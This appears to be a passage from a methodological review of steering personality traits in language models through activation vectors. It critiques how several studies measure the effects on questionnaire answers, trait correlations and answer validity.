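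A straight-line response is useful for adjusting a model's behaviour gradually, but it is little evidence about whether one trait changed, because the proof above assumes a straight-line response for every item, whatever its sensitivity. The scores also came from written replies, not from the questionnaire. During these sweeps, a classifier rated each reply without seeing the situation. It had been trained on the same 1,000 statements that produced the vector, so a vector that only made the replies sound like those statements would have scored well.

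Steering generally affected written replies most at layers near the middle of the model, but its effects on questionnaire answers showed no such pattern. If one trait governed both, we would expect the same layers to matter for both. However, each questionnaire answer was a single letter, which gives the vector less opportunity to act.

The vectors also changed scores for other traits. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked these four relations and found the expected signs in 46% of the cases they could evaluate. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 models, but conscientiousness and neuroticism moved in opposite directions, as expected, in only one. No model matched all four relations. Blas and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a gap between what models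 have learned and human psychology.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Human trait correlations describe differences between people, whereas the steering correlations describe one model at ten strengths of one vector. The analysis included only series with an R² of at least 0.75 against α, and any two scores that follow α this closely must correlate at 0.5 or more in absolute value, even if one moved by two points and the other by a hundredth of a point. The correlations therefore mostly show whether a side effect went up or down. An irregular side effect could come from the trait, the tone of the statements or the vector's strength.

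The multi-trait version of the proportionality test would be more informative. On the IPIP-NEO-120, changes in five traits would have to account for the shifts of 120 items, which leaves 115 degrees of freedom for testing the model. Blas and colleagues gave the full questionnaire at every step of their main sweeps, so they must have collected the answers this test needs, but they report averages by trait. Their repository is public, so a researcher could rerun the sweeps and analyze each item separately.

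### Sixteen vectors and sixteen subscales

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) come closest to a table of different manipulations in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires as personas. The questionnaires had 114 items and 16 subscales in total, on subjects such as empathy, mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life. For each subscale, they fitted one direction to predict the students' scores from the model's activations. They then steered along each direction at seven strengths from −2 to 2, and measured how fast the expected answers on every subscale rose or fell with steering strength.

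The result is a 16 × 16 table, with the steered subscale in the rows and the answered one in the columns. Hsu and colleagues first subtracted the row and column averages to remove the effects of vectors that raise all answers and subscales that react to every vector. They then tested whether the remaining pattern resembled the correlations between subscales in the students, for example whether a vector for loneliness lowered life satisfaction. The correlation between the two patterns was r = 0.28 (p = 0.009) in one run with Llama 3 8B Instruct, and r = 0.14 (p = 0.216) in another that used directions made from contrasting prompts for nine of the subscales.

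A correlation of 0.28 means that the human pattern accounts for about 8% of the variation in the steering effects. Nine subscales give only 36 pairs to compare instead of 120, so the second result doesn't contradict the first. But Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory. They report a weaker result from a separate run of the same model, and the size of the effect depended on the layer and on how they made the directions.

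In their contrasting prompts, Hsu and colleagues represented a high scorer by giving the highest possible answer to every item of the subscale, and a low scorer by giving the lowest. If they used raw answers, as their description suggests, the high scorer also gave the highest answer to reverse-keyed items. The short extraversion scale they used has one regular item and one reverse-keyed item, so the "high" person would agree with both, and the vector would represent agreement more than extraversion.

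Even a perfect match in the relations between subscales would not show that the items within a subscale moved in proportion to their loadings. The design is nearly ideal for testing this, because Hsu and colleagues recorded the response to each vector item by item before they summarised it by subscale. Their questionnaires include the Satisfaction with Life Scale, whose five items, measured under 16 vectors and an unsteered condition, would give T1 60 degrees of freedom. The regret item that broke the pattern in the American survey might also break it here. Nine of the loneliness scale's 20 items are reverse-keyed, which is enough to separate a push towards agreement from a change in the trait. The paper's repository contains the code and the students' item answers.

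Steering along a direction may also change the answers through a mechanism that the model does not use when it answers unsteered. In the instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the similarities among the 16 directions resembled the human correlations well (r = 0.66). In the version without instruction tuning, they hardly did (r = 0.13). Yet this version, too, gave answers on one questionnaire that fitted a student's answers on another, and even exaggerated the human correlations. A model can thus answer as if it had the traits without having the directions that this method looks for.

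### Changing what an item seems to be about

One such route is the model's recognition of what an item measures. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct the 60 items of a Big Five questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each item belongs to. They identified single units that responded selectively to items of one trait, then set the units for a target trait to very high values and the units for the item's true trait to very low ones.

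A classifier reading the model's activations identified the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's own answers matched the target in at most about 50% of cases, and attempts to induce agreeableness or neuroticism often produced "extraversion" instead. These results required intervening on 30% of the units across the whole model. Changing units in only one layer had almost no effect on the answers.

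The experiment shows that an activation reading can follow an intervention much more closely than the output does. The model never rated itself on the items, so the effect on a personality score is unknown. A classifier reading that a vector "raised extraversion" inside the model is therefore weak evidence about its questionnaire answers. Researchers could use the classification task as a check. If a vector also makes the model label more items as extraverted, some of the rise in the score may come from a change in how it reads the items.

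### When steering destroys the answers

Strong steering can leave few usable answers, which can make the score very misleading. Zhang and colleagues compared their features with mean-difference vectors in an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model had to give advice on everyday situations, explain its reasoning and pick an option that reflected either a high or low level of a trait. A program marked answers as invalid if they were incoherent or contained no recognisable choice. The table gives the results for neuroticism, with the third column equal to the product of the first two.

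| Condition | Valid answers | High-neuroticism choices among valid answers | High-neuroticism choices among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95.9% | 21.2% | 20.3% |
| Mean-difference vector, towards neuroticism | 14.1% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Mean-difference vector, away from neuroticism | 28.3% | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| Autoencoder feature, towards neuroticism | 96.1% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| Autoencoder feature, away from neuroticism | 94.4% | 10.2% | 9.6% |

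The mean-difference vector raised neurotic choices from 21% to 93% of valid answers, but only because nearly all the other valid answers disappeared, and the number of neurotic choices actually fell. The autoencoder feature doubled the number of neurotic choices with no loss of valid answers, so steering neuroticism does not in itself cause that loss. Zhang and colleagues took the strength of 2 for the mean-difference vectors from an earlier study and did not tune it for this model, so a lower strength might have worked better.

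The same comparison shows that a vector can have an effect that does not depend on its sign. For extraversion, the share of extraverted choices was 44.6% without steering, 29.5% with the mean-difference vector and 14.3% with the vector reversed. The effect of the direction is half the difference between the two steered shares, or 7.6 points. The average of the steered shares is 22.7 points below the unsteered share, and this larger effect occurred whichever way the vector pointed. Running every item at +α and −α would let a researcher separate the two components for each item in the same way.

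Invalid answers are a particular problem for tests on single items. Suppose 14% of the answers to an item are valid under steering, and those average 4.7 on a five-point scale. If the missing answers could have been anything from 1 to 5, the average over all answers could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 5.0. The vector may also have the largest effect on the items that lose the most answers, so the shifts measured from the remaining answers can look proportional or disproportionate by accident.

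When a model is forced to choose one of the five options, as in Blas and colleagues' questionnaire, it has to pick a valid answer even if it would otherwise have produced gibberish. To guard against this, they also gave the model the written situations at the same steering strengths and stopped when its replies were no longer fluent. A researcher who has the answer probabilities can check more directly by adding up the probabilities of the five options for each item before rescaling them to add up to 1. The amount by which the sum falls short of 1 is the probability the model gave to other outputs.
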